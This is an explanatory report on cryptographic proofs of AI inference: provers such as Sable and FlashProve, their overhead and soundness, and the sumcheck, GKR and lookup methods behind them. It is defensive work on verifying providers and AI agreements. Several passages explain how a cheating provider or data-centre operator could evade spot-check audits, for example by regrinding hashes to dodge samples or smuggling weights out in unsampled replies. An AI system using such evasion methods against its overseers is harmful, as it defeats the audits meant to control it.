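# Will zero-knowledge proofs and verifiable computation become practical for AI within a decade?

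## What does a cryptographic proof of an AI computation show?

A cryptographic proof of an AI computation is a file that accompanies a result and lets someone else check how it was produced without repeating the work. Such proofs are a form of verifiable computation, the general name for methods of checking another party's computation without fully redoing it. The prover produces the proof, and the verifier checks it. Cryptographers have developed the theory since the 1980s, mostly for computations far smaller than those of a modern language model. A proof can cover a single answer from a model, which is the simpler case, or part of the model's training.

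Suppose a company pays for access to a large language model through an API, the interface through which its software sends prompts to the provider's servers. The company gets only text back. The provider may have run the model it advertised, a smaller one from the same family, or a quantised copy, which stores its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider replacing a 405-billion-parameter Llama model with a 70-billion-parameter one. They note that the motive need not be fraud, since an operator under heavy load may reroute requests. Resellers make the problem worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell indirect access to leading closed models, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites measurements of silent downgrades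 and billing deviations among such services.

Reading the answers closely does not reliably show which model produced them. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised copies, but accuracy stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier separated unrelated models about 98% of the time, so the method can detect a swap to an unrelated model but not to a quantised copy. Asking the model its name does not work either, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different one. A provider can also swap models on only a small share of requests, which *API-TAIL* (2026) treats as the hard case and the economically important one. Statistical audits can gather evidence against a provider over many requests, but they cannot show which model produced a particular answer, as a proof can.

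### From commitment to check

Sable, a prover that Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built for models whose weights anyone can download, is a good example to follow through.

The provider, or whoever releases the model, first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes all of them before any customer sends a prompt. The usual construction is a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that is practically impossible to reproduce from different data. The tree applies this function to each block of weights, then to groups of the resulting strings, and so on until only one or a handful remain as the fingerprint. Changing any weight changes the fingerprint. The prover can later open the commitment at chosen positions by revealing the values there and the few hashes that link them to the fingerprint. The verifier then knows those values were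 in place from the start.

The customer then sends a prompt and a nonce, which is a random number the customer chooses. Language models usually pick each word with some randomness. Sable derives that randomness from the nonce, the prompt and the commitment, so the provider cannot try different random values until it gets a reply it likes. The provider runs the model and returns the reply.

The next stage takes the most computation. The prover assembles the witness, which consists of all the computation's intermediate values. For a request of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to a model with 32 billion parameters, Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers, including the model's weights. The prover must then answer random challenges that test whether these numbers satisfy the model's equations in the exact arithmetic of a finite field. It computes the challenges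 by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it must fix its data before it can know the challenges. This also reduces the exchange to a single message.

Finally, the customer runs the verifier on the commitment, the prompt, the reply and the proof. If the verifier accepts, the customer has good grounds to believe that the committed weights, applied to this prompt with this nonce and these sampling settings, yield exactly this reply, and that the reply stops where the stopping rule requires. Solberg included the stopping condition because otherwise every beginning of a valid reply would also count as valid, and a server could save money by cutting replies short.

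The strength of the evidence from a proof depends on soundness, the property that a false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. In Sable, that chance is at most 2<sup>−103</sup> for each hash that a cheating prover computes. A cheating prover who computed 2<sup>60</sup> hashes would succeed with probability at most 2<sup>−43</sup>, about one in nine trillion. Such bounds apply to the protocol on paper and assume that the hash function behaves like a source of true randomness. They do not cover the software. Help Net Security reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the FlashProve team proved soundness in the proof-checking language Lean but would not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

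### Short proofs and secret weights

Two further properties, succinctness and zero knowledge, often occur together, and many people conflate them. A succinct proof is short and takes much less work to check than the computation it covers takes to run. If it consists of a single message, it is called a SNARK. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. The formal test is whether a program without access to the secrets could produce something indistinguishable from a real proof. If it could, a real proof cannot reveal the secrets.

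Sable comes much closer to the first property than to the second. Its proof for the 4,096-token request is 135 MiB, which is large for a download but small compared with 117 billion numbers. One CPU core can check it in 19 seconds. That is longer than a GPU took to produce the reply, which was under 2 seconds, but the checker needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights.

The same proofs leak the weights, and Solberg calculates how fast. Sable arranges the weights in columns of 2<sup>23</sup> values and encodes each column as 2<sup>24</sup> symbols, any half of which determine the column. This redundancy helps make the proof sound, because two different columns differ in at least half of their symbols, so checking a modest number of random symbols will expose a substitution. Each column's symbols are divided into 2<sup>22</sup> groups of four, and each proof reveals 153 groups at random.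 Someone who has collected T proofs therefore holds an expected share of 1 − e<sup>−153T/2<sup>22</sup></sup> of each column's symbols. The share reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, which is enough to recover every weight with linear algebra. This does no harm if the model is already public, but a company that released that many proofs for a secret model would be publishing its weights.

FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are still short, about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens. A commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and preserves this secrecy for roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to make another. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve does not hide the architecture, and Anthropic did not address the risk that the time a proof takes might reveal information.

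### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof certifies only that the model's arithmetic was done correctly. If the committed model gives the wrong date for a battle, a proof that it gave that date is still valid. If someone trained a backdoor into the weights before the provider committed to them, a proof of the backdoor's output is also valid. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent proposal despite its name, lists the truth of outside tools' outputs among the things it does not try to guarantee, so a false search result that a model repeats would pass.

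Part of the safety question can be answered by computation, though. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with private weights reaches a stated score on a public test, so outsiders don't have to trust the developer's claim. People still have to judge whether the test measures anything worth knowing.

A proof also does not establish that no other computation took place. As Song notes, it shows that the prover holds a record of a compliant computation, but not which chip did what. A provider has little financial reason to exploit this, since producing the record afterward costs at least as much as honest service. But it could also feed the prompt to a second model or keep it for training, and the proof would look the same. This gap may be modest for a customer, but it would be serious in arms control, because a state could prove every computation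 it declared and run an undeclared one elsewhere.

A proof shows customers that they got the model they asked for only if they can trust the source of its fingerprint. A server that supplies its own fingerprint can commit to a cheaper model and then correctly prove that the cheaper model answered. Solberg therefore requires that the fingerprint come from a public registry and never from the server. Anyone can recompute an open model's fingerprint from its published weights, but outsiders can't do this for a closed model. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the customer then needs a trusted party to vouch for the fingerprint. An evaluator could do this by recording the fingerprint of the model it tested. Customers would then know that they were getting the tested model, which may matter more to them than the model's name.

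A proof may also cover a different function from the one a provider normally runs. Language models usually run in floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the hardware and with the other requests being processed. Sable and FlashProve instead prove an integer version, which does not always choose the same next word. Ticong reports that when FlashProve's researchers scored 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point engine, none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider serving the floating-point model would therefore fail an exact check. Song's design keeps the ordinary arithmetic, accepts small deviations, and checks only random parts of the computation to reduce overhead. Under its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work and still pass. Song argues that real-world cheating is cruder than that, which is plausible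 when a provider substitutes an entirely different model. A buyer would still need to check the settings before relying on a claim that a computation was "verified".

### Who would want one

Customers could use a proof to confirm that they received the model they paid for. Outside evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one the public gets. Regulators could make sure that providers serve only approved models, a use that Anthropic itself suggests. Countries that sign an AI agreement could check one another's compliance without handing over weights or data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes the case for such checks but proposes starting with confidential computing, in which the chip protects the code it runs and attests to it. All four groups could instead use such chips or rerun the computation on other machines. Both methods take less computation than proofs, but the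 chips require trust in their manufacturer and rerunning requires access to the weights.

### Overhead

The overhead of a proof is the ratio of the resources needed to produce it to the resources needed for the plain computation. This ratio depends heavily on which resources one counts and what one takes as the plain computation.

Sable's overhead depends on which serving software it is compared with. Its 4,096-token proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Solberg's own serving software does the underlying work in 1.86 seconds on the same GPU, so the proof takes about 50 times as long. A widely used engine running the model in 8-bit floating point takes a little over a second, which puts the overhead at about 90 times.

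Batching also raises the overhead, because serving many requests at once cuts the GPU time that each one takes. In Solberg's measurements, a 4,096-token prompt with a 512-token reply occupies the GPU for about 20 seconds when served alone and for about 2.4 seconds when it shares the GPU with 31 others. If proving time grows in proportion to length, a proof of that exchange would take a little over 100 seconds, which is about 5 times the GPU time of the lone request and more than 40 times that of the batched one. Proving in batches also takes less compute per sequence, but only by about a third when Sable proves four sequences together. An overhead measured against a lone request can therefore be much lower than one measured against batched serving.

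Proving overhead can be measured in wall-clock time or GPU time. Wall-clock time matters to someone waiting for the proof, and a provider can shorten it by spreading the work over more chips. GPU time is the total across all chips, so spreading the work does not reduce it. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve, with one GPU proving and eight serving, has an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 at the heaviest load. At 72 times, the single GPU would need nearly 600 times as long to prove the work as the eight-GPU server took to do it.

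Energy use is proportional to GPU time only if the chip draws the same power when proving as when running the model, which isn't safe to assume. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) observe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that GPU provers run almost entirely on the chip's integer circuits and until very recently left idle the matrix units that do most of the computation in AI. Solberg's proof costs 6.4 cents at 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour, and the ratio in money equals the ratio in GPU time as long as prover and server rent the same card at the same rate. A provider would pay less by proving overnight on cheaper cards, and somewhat more if it had to pay for the 290 GB of ordinary memory that FlashProve's prover needs. None of these ratios includes the verifier's download or the seconds it spends checking the proof.

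*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that producing a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the computation it covers, but that much of the gap has closed in the last two years. For a model of 400 billion parameters, the overhead in GPU time is now roughly 70 to 95 times. The question is whether it will fall enough by about 2036 for customers, evaluators, regulators or states to accept it routinely.

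## How cheap must a proof be to count as practical?

The answer depends on how many replies a provider has to prove. The provider might attach a proof to every reply, or produce one only on request for high-stakes replies. Or it might prove only a random sample of past replies, chosen by an auditor.

For Sable, processing a 4,096-token request with Solberg's serving software costs about 0.13 cents, and proving it costs 6.4 cents. A million such requests a day would cost about 1,300 dollars to serve and another 64,000 dollars to prove. Proving only a random thousand of them would cost 64 dollars.

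### The arithmetic of spot checks

If a provider proves a fraction f of its requests, and each proof costs h times as much as serving the request, proving adds f × h times the cost of serving. If c of its replies are false, the probability that none is caught is (1 − f)<sup>c</sup>. This assumes that the auditor selects each request independently and that a false reply always fails the check if selected.

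With an overhead of 80, close to FlashProve's, proving a sample of one request in 1,000 adds 80/1,000, or 8%, to the computation. A single false reply has a 99.9% chance of escaping detection, but the chance that 3,000 false replies all escape is 0.999<sup>3,000</sup>, or about 5%.

At a given sampling rate, the chance of catching a provider that swaps models depends on the number of false replies, whatever the total traffic. If one reply in 1,000 is checked at random, a provider that handles a million requests a day and swaps the model on 1% of them sends 10,000 false replies and has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going the day undetected. But if a small customer sends 500 requests and receives 50 false replies, sampling at the same rate will miss all 50 about 95% of the time. Small customers therefore need an auditor who pools their requests with everyone else's.

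Lowering the overhead h lets a provider prove more of its requests on the same budget, so false replies are likely to be detected sooner. With a budget of 10% of serving cost, the provider can prove a fraction 0.1/h of its requests, which gives a 95% chance of detecting at least one false reply once it has sent about 30 × h of them.

| Overhead | Share of requests proved for 10% added cost | False replies needed for 95% detection |
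|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 80 | 1 in 800 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a less favourable case, in which a proof exposes a false reply only 1% of the time. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, sends requests and later demands proofs of some replies. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, each audit has one chance in 1,000 of exposing it, so 95% detection takes about 3,000 audits. If a proof always exposed a false reply, 29 audits would be enough. Either number is negligible for a service that answers billions of requests a day. But these figures depend heavily on the assumption that the provider cheats on at least 10% of requests. If it swapped models on only one request in 1,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 proofs with the weaker test. The provider must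 also be unable to recognise the auditor, or it will answer the auditor's requests honestly.

The product f × h leaves out the overhead of keeping records. The provider doesn't know which replies the auditor will pick, so it has to keep enough information to prove any of them later. Guo and colleagues report that their scheme reduces throughput by about 1%. Song measured losses between 1% and 13% when recording the intermediate values of a 4-billion-parameter model, depending on the batch size and the length of the text. At 13%, recording alone would exceed a 10% budget. An exact integer model mostly avoids this problem, because the provider can store the prompt, the reply and the random seed and recompute the rest.

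Song reports that for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, proving a reply takes about 103 times as long as generating it, even though the prover covers only sampled parts of the computation. Song therefore proposes auditing at most 1% of replies, so that proving costs roughly no more than serving. Auditing the full 1% would still roughly double the provider's bill. To keep the increase within 10%, the provider could prove only about one reply in 1,000.

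### Is an overhead of a million tolerable?

In 2026, people working on verifying AI agreements debated whether sampling could make even a millionfold overhead acceptable. They wanted to confirm that a data centre was only answering prompts and not secretly training a model. One wrong answer matters little for that purpose, but false outputs could carry hidden data, such as the results of training, out of the building.

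Proofs might be practical even if proving a token takes a million times as much computation as generating it. Suppose the operator sets aside 0.1% of the data centre's compute for proofs. It can then prove one token in a billion. If an auditor picks those tokens at random, a cheating operator should expect to send out roughly a billion false tokens before the auditor finds one. A token can carry about two bytes, so the operator could leak a couple of gigabytes. That is far less than a full update to a trillion-parameter model, which takes about a terabyte at one byte per parameter.

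The reply was that nobody can prove one token by itself, because a language model computes each token from all the text before it. A proof of the last token in a 10,000-token conversation also has to cover the processing of the other 9,999, which multiplies the work by about 10,000. The same 0.1% of compute would then be enough to prove only one token in ten trillion.

*Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method, cites a time of 58.8 seconds on an H100 GPU for FlashProve to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt. That is very slow for one token. But Ticong reports that checking every token of a reply within the same window took no measurably longer than checking one, although Solberg notes that FlashProve applies a looser criterion to those tokens. Proving a whole reply together could therefore spread the time spent on the context over many tokens.

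The auditor should therefore sample whole requests. Sampling one request in a billion covers, on average, one token in a billion, so the overhead returns to 0.1% as long as proving time grows in proportion to length. In Sable it nearly does, since proving four times as many tokens (16,384 instead of 4,096) takes 4.3 times as long.

This answers the objection for customers, since a provider that swaps the model makes the whole reply false. It works less well in arms control, where a cheating operator would pack its false tokens into as few requests as possible. A billion false requests of 10,000 tokens each could carry about 20 terabytes. That is the same ten trillion false tokens that would escape if the auditor sampled single tokens and also had to prove their context. Sampling whole requests lets each proof check more tokens, but each request the auditor doesn't pick can also contain more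 false ones.

Another proposal treats each step of generation as a separate computation. The operator commits to the intermediate results that the model stores for earlier tokens, and the auditor asks for a proof of one step that takes those results as given. But a false step can hide data in the stored results as well as in the token. At a rough estimate of 30 kilobytes per step for a recent large model, a billion false steps could hide 30 terabytes. Proofs that cover very few tokens may also save little time. Lim and Yong (2026) found in *Seal, Then Sample* that doubling the context from 8 to 16 tokens raised the proving time for a 1.1-billion-parameter model only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds, because handling the weights took most of the time.

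The overhead therefore matters for spot checks even when the proofs take little compute. At an overhead of a million, a cheater could smuggle out a trillion-parameter model several times over. At an overhead of 80, the same 0.1% of compute would prove one request in 80,000. A cheater could then expect to get away with about 80,000 false requests, which at 10,000 tokens each would carry under two gigabytes.

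### When a sample is not enough

Sampling works best against a provider that cheats to save money, because such a provider has to cheat often to save much. Cheating on the 4,096-token request above saves at most 0.13 cents. If the auditor catches one in every 1,000 false replies, a penalty of more than $1.30 for each one caught would make cheating unprofitable.

An attacker who has broken into a server may need only one false reply, perhaps a few altered lines in a program that a bank is about to install. Proving one reply in 1,000 would almost certainly miss it. Proving half of all replies would still give the attacker an even chance of escaping detection, and if each proof costs 80 times as much as the reply it checks, the proofs would cost 40 times as much as the service.

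A proof on request suits this case better. Infobae reports that Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve include detecting a compromised server and showing that a particular model carried out a security analysis. Someone who commissions such an analysis can ask for a proof of that one reply, and a few cents is trivial compared with the cost of acting on a forged reply. The total cost is again f × h, where f is now the share of replies that people want proved. Customers must be able to ask for the proof after the reply arrives. If they had to mark important requests in advance, a dishonest provider could run the right model for those and a cheaper one for the rest.

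Sampling inside a single reply has the same weakness. Lim and Yong divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2 into 163 chunks. They always proved the two that touch the prompt and the answer, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. A single false chunk among the 161 has a 1.9% chance of being detected. If the same fault recurred in many runs, it would take 37 audits to have a 50% chance of catching it and 160 to have a 95% chance. Sampling also saves less time than the share of chunks skipped suggests. On the smaller model, proving 7 of 47 chunks, or 15%, took 22% of the time needed to prove them all.

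These probabilities hold only if the provider fixes its results before anyone draws the sample. In a step Lim and Yong call sealing, the provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks before it learns which chunks it must prove. It would be unsafe to let the provider derive the sample by hashing its own commitment, as it does with the challenges inside an ordinary proof. It could alter some irrelevant value, hash again and repeat until the sample missed the false chunks. Each attempt has only a tiny chance of success against an ordinary proof, but a much larger one against a spot check. On the small model GPT-2, Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt, so if the sample would expose a cheat 99 times in 100, the provider would need about 100 attempts, which would take little more than a second.

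The random choice should therefore come from the auditor or from a public source of randomness that produces its value after the commitment. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proves a detection bound that holds even if the cheater knows the sampling policy, provided the draw uses fresh randomness after the commitment. Lim and Yong add that the provider must not be able to register several versions and choose among them afterwards, or retry under a new session number. The provider could also refuse to answer a challenge that would expose it, so the audit needs a rule for missing proofs. Treating them as failures is fair only if honest providers almost never miss one. Song's target is at most about one failure in a million replies.

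Finally, a sample can only include computations that are on the list, so a provider could leave its false replies off and prove everything else. If the provider publishes a commitment to each day's replies, customers can check that the replies they received are included. This safeguard can fail in arms control, where the recipient of an undeclared computation may be part of the conspiracy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between a computing cluster and the outside world to hash all traffic in both directions. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash for checks in a secure facility. This would give the auditor a list that doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, at least for traffic through those cables.

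### Waiting, downloading and checking

A proof can take little GPU time per request and still arrive too late. FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, or around nine seconds per 1,024-token request, but only by proving 24 requests together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Proving one request alone takes the 58.8 seconds that *Maverick* cites, which is quicker for the customer but uses more than six times as much GPU time per request. Either delay is fine for an auditor looking into last week's replies, but too long for a program that has to decide within a second whether to act on an answer.

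Size becomes a problem mainly when every reply needs a proof. FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB each, so proving a million replies a day would produce almost 19 terabytes of proofs, while proving one in 1,000 of them would produce almost 19 gigabytes. Sable's proofs are larger, from 106 to 477 MiB depending on the model and the length of the text.

Help Net Security reports that checking a FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so adding threads would barely shorten the wait for a single proof. At 21 seconds each, checking a million proofs a day would keep about 240 threads busy all day. A company could easily rent that many, but someone using a phone would not want to wait 21 seconds after every message.

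Memory restricts where the prover can run. Sable needs up to 188 GB of system memory in addition to the GPU, FlashProve needs more, and Lim and Yong used a machine with 2 TB for their 70-billion-parameter run. A provider can set aside a few such machines for audits far more easily than it can equip a whole fleet. FlashProve also handles at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out many of the long documents and conversations for which someone might want a proof.

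### Two thresholds

Ratios are the most useful standard, because rates such as tokens per second change with every new chip. In October 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, urged cryptographers to report overhead as the ratio of the time a computation takes with cryptography to the time it takes without. According to Coinpedia's *Vitalik Buterin Proposes New Way to Measure Ethereum’s Crypto Performance*, Buterin conceded that hardware still affects this ratio somewhat, since the two versions may differ in how they run in parallel or use memory.

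This report counts proofs of every reply as practical if their overhead is below 10, meaning that proving a reply takes less than 10 times the GPU time of generating it with ordinary batched serving of the same model. This threshold is a lenient convention. At an overhead of 10, a provider would need eleven times its present computing power to prove every reply. A bank or hospital might pay for that, but most chatbot users would not. Proving every reply with only 10% more computing power would require an overhead of 0.1, and no known method comes close to that.

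Spot checks count as practical if they add less than 10% to the cost of serving, including the cost of recording. Trusted hardware adds a similar amount. Song cites throughput losses of 2.9% on a busy H100 and 15.4% when it handles one request at a time. The 10% limit needs a minimum sampling rate, since a provider could otherwise meet it at any overhead by proving almost nothing. If one request in 1,000 is proved and 1 or 2% is set aside for recording, proving a request has to cost less than 80 or 90 times as much as serving it. FlashProve is already near that limit for short texts. Proofs on request don't need a fixed limit, because the buyer can weigh the price and wait for each proof against what depends on the reply.

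## Why does proving a model's output cost more than producing it?

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. At each layer, the model multiplies a table of numbers, with one row per token, by tables of weights. Proving that a large matrix product is correct takes only a small fraction of the work of computing it. A proof that covered only these products would have an overhead close to zero, whereas Sable's is about 50. Most of the overhead comes from proving the steps between the products and from tying the whole computation to committed data.

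### Proving a matrix product

*Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) showed how to prove a matrix product with a single run of the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a few short rounds and one final check. The protocol suits matrix multiplication because every entry of the product is a sum.

In a 2-by-2 example of the steps, matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Both parties use an operation called folding, which merges two numbers u and v into (1 − r)u + rv for some random r.

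1. The prover sends C. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 for the rows and 5 for the columns, and folds C down to a single number. Folding the rows gives −2 × (19, 22) + 3 × (43, 50) = (91, 106). Folding those two numbers gives −4 × 91 + 5 × 106 = 166, which is 65 modulo 101.
2. The prover folds the rows of A with the same 3, which gives (7, 8), and the columns of B with the same 5, which gives (10, 12). If C is correct, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must also equal 65. It does, since the sum is again 166.
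3. The prover now has to convince the verifier of that sum. It sends the polynomial g(x) = (7 + x)(10 + 2x) = 70 + 24x + 2x<sup>2</sup>, which equals the first term of the sum at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96, which is 65 modulo 101.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198, or 97 modulo 101. Folding once more with 4 turns (7, 8) into 11 and (10, 12) into 18. The verifier accepts if 11 × 18 equals 97 modulo 101, which it does.

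Suppose the prover had changed the last entry of C from 50 to 51. The folded value in step 1 would be 80 instead of 65, so the prover would need a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 80. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the verifier's next random number has at least a 99 in 101 chance of exposing the false one. The prover would also escape if one of the verifier's first two numbers were 0, because the changed entry would then drop out of the folded value. Real systems make both kinds of escape negligibly likely by drawing the random numbers from a much larger field, such as Sable's, which has about 2<sup>124</sup> elements.

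With larger matrices, the sum in step 2 has more terms, so the sumcheck takes more rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* puts the prover's work in those rounds at about 24,600 multiplications and as many additions. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. The messages are also small. The lecture slides *Lecture 5* put them at 264 bytes for 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, not counting the matrices themselves.

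### Why the overhead could be close to zero

Most of the prover's extra work is the folding in step 2. Suppose a model multiplies a table of T tokens, each with d numbers, by a d-by-d table of weights, which takes about T·d<sup>2</sup> multiplications. Folding the token table takes about T·d multiplications, and folding the weights takes about d<sup>2</sup>. The extra work is therefore about 1/d + 1/T of the original work.

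With d = 4,096, the extra work is about 0.12% when the model processes 1,024 tokens together and about 3% with 32 tokens. With a single token it is 100%, because folding the weights takes as many multiplications as the product itself. Long or batched inputs need much less extra work per token because the prover folds the weights only once for all of them.

In Thaler's measurements, doubling the size of the matrices halved the prover's percentage overhead, as the formula predicts. Multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds, and the prover needed another 0.03 seconds, or 1.4%. At 2,048 by 2,048, multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the extra work took 0.13 seconds, or 0.7%.

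Although a model writes its reply one token at a time, the prover starts from the finished text, so it can run the model over the prompt and reply in a single pass. This avoids proving each token separately (T = 1), which would take more computation. Solberg does this in Sable, where T is the length of the whole exchange. Proving several requests together spreads the d<sup>2</sup> term over more tokens, but in Sable anyone who checks the batch has to see every prompt in it, so a provider can't safely combine different customers' requests.

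The d<sup>2</sup> term can also shrink. Li and colleagues give a protocol whose computation grows only with the number of non-zero weights. For models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, their theoretical estimate is that the prover would be 45 times faster than with a protocol that doesn't take advantage of the zeros. Few of the models that people pay for have such weights, so the protocol matters more for models developers could build than for proofs of today's models.

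### Chaining the layers

A simpler check for matrix products, due to Freivalds, requires no extra work from the prover. The verifier multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random vector and compares the results. But the verifier needs all three matrices, and a customer checking a model has neither the weights nor the values passed between layers.

Thaler's protocol doesn't require the prover to send those numbers. In the example, the verifier was left with the claim that A folds to 11. If A were the output of an earlier layer, the prover could prove that claim with another sumcheck, which would end in a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the model's input. The verifier knows the input and can fold it alone, so the prover doesn't have to send A or commit to it. Each sumcheck also leaves a claim about a weight matrix, such as B folding to 18, which the prover proves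 by opening its commitment to the weights.

This chaining is the central idea of GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that works for any computation made of layers of additions and multiplications. It also greatly reduces communication. In Thaler's example, computing the diameter of a graph with a million nodes involves repeated matrix products. Chained sumchecks need a few kilobytes of messages, while sending the intermediate matrices would take terabytes.

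In early versions, the prover was far too slow, because a direct implementation takes time proportional to at least S<sup>3</sup> for a computation with S operations. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, but the log S factor still slowed the prover by well over ten times for a few million operations. Thaler then removed that factor for computations with a regular structure, and the resulting prover took less than 10 times as long as a C++ program that only did the calculation. *Libra*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, made the prover's time proportional to S for every layered computation and added zero knowledge.

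So in theory, it has long been possible to prove any such computation with a small constant overhead, and large matrix products with almost none. But these results count operations in a finite field, and they assume that the machine performs each operation in one step and that the computation consists of additions and multiplications. Neither assumption holds for a language model on an AI chip.

### The price of field arithmetic

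AI chips are fast because they have special units for multiplying blocks of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Field elements are larger, at 31 to 64 bits in recent systems and about 256 bits in systems whose commitments use elliptic curves. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers takes many smaller multiplications. Even on an ordinary processor, the matrix product that took Thaler 2.17 seconds with 64-bit integers took 9.11 seconds in a field of about 2<sup>61</sup> elements. Redoing the whole product in the field, if the prover had to do that first, would take far longer than the prover's 0.03 seconds.

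A prover can avoid redoing the model's computation in field arithmetic if the model uses integers and every sum stays below the field's modulus. Integer and field arithmetic then give the same results, so the chip can compute the products in its fast units. A large modulus makes it easier to keep the sums within range, but operations in a small field take less computation.

A small modulus also makes it easier to cheat. Modulo 101, 50 and 151 are the same, so the prover in the example could have replaced the last entry of C with 151 and passed every check. Sable's modulus is about 2.1 billion. One entry of a matrix product in its model can reach about 540 million, and some later steps multiply such numbers further. Solberg therefore has to prove a bound on each value that might otherwise be replaced by a false value equal to it modulo the prime.

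The random challenges can't come from this small field either, because a cheating prover would be too likely to guess them. Each of Sable's challenges consists of four field elements. Once the prover folds its data with the first challenge, each value in the data also consists of four elements, and multiplying two such values directly takes 16 multiplications of single elements.

### Lookups for rounding and softmax

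Sumcheck requires each step to be a low-degree polynomial, but many steps in a language model aren't. The most common of these is rounding. After each matrix product, an integer model divides the results by a power of two and rounds them to keep them from growing.

The prover can prove that a number was rounded correctly with a multiplication and a check that the result lies in a fixed range. Suppose an entry of the product is 1,000 and the model divides it by 32, which gives 31.25 and rounds to 31. The prover commits to 31 and shows that 1,000 + 16 − 32 × 31, which is 24, lies between 0 and 31. Committing to 30 would give 56 and committing to 32 would give −8, both outside the range.

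A lookup argument proves many such checks together by showing that every number appears in a fixed table, here the numbers from 0 to 31. Solberg, like Lim and Yong, uses a method called LogUp. Suppose the numbers to check are 24, 7 and 24. The prover commits to a count of how often it used each table entry, which is twice for 24 and once for 7. It then proves that

1/(Z − 24) + 1/(Z − 7) + 1/(Z − 24) = 2/(Z − 24) + 1/(Z − 7)

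at a random Z. If one of the numbers were 56, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 56), and no choice of counts for the table entries could produce that term on the right. The two sides would then differ at almost every Z. The prover adds up the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and uses GKR to prove the additions, so it doesn't have to commit to any of the intermediate fractions.

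The same method also works for functions such as the exponential. The table then holds input-output pairs, and a random multiplier combines each pair into one number.

LogUp can miss a false number if a proof makes too many lookups. In a field with modulus p, a false number a that appears exactly p times contributes p/(Z − a), which is zero, so LogUp misses it. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times its modulus. Solberg splits them into chunks of at most 2<sup>30</sup>, about a billion, each with its own counts.

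In Sable, rounding one entry of a typical matrix product takes one committed number and two lookups. The second lookup ensures that the result is small enough to be unambiguous modulo the prime. This is little work compared with the thousands of multiplications needed to compute the entry. A version that also clips the result to 8 bits needs three committed numbers. Choosing the next word adds more lookups, because the prover must compare the chosen word's score with the scores of all 152,064 vocabulary entries to show that it is the highest.

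Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones, takes much more computation to prove, relative to its arithmetic. The model computes a score for every pair of tokens, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights by taking their exponentials. Sable needs one committed number and one lookup for each pair in each of the 40 parallel attention units, or heads, in each of 64 layers. The model itself does only about 256 multiplications per pair and head.

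The number of token pairs in attention grows with the square of the input's length. At 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to about 22 billion softmax values, less than a fifth of its 117 billion committed numbers. At 16,384 tokens, it commits to about 350 billion, more than half of a total of roughly 600 billion. The formula 1/d + 1/T, in which overhead falls as inputs get longer, covers only the products with weights. For long texts, the growing work of proving attention works against that reduction.

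### Commitments and openings

GKR lets the prover avoid committing to the raw matrix products and to the attention scores before softmax. But the chain of sumchecks breaks wherever the model rounds or applies softmax, because neither operation is a polynomial in its inputs, so the prover has to supply the results and commit to them. In an integer model, the prover has to do this after almost every product, so GKR saves less than it would if the layers followed one another directly.

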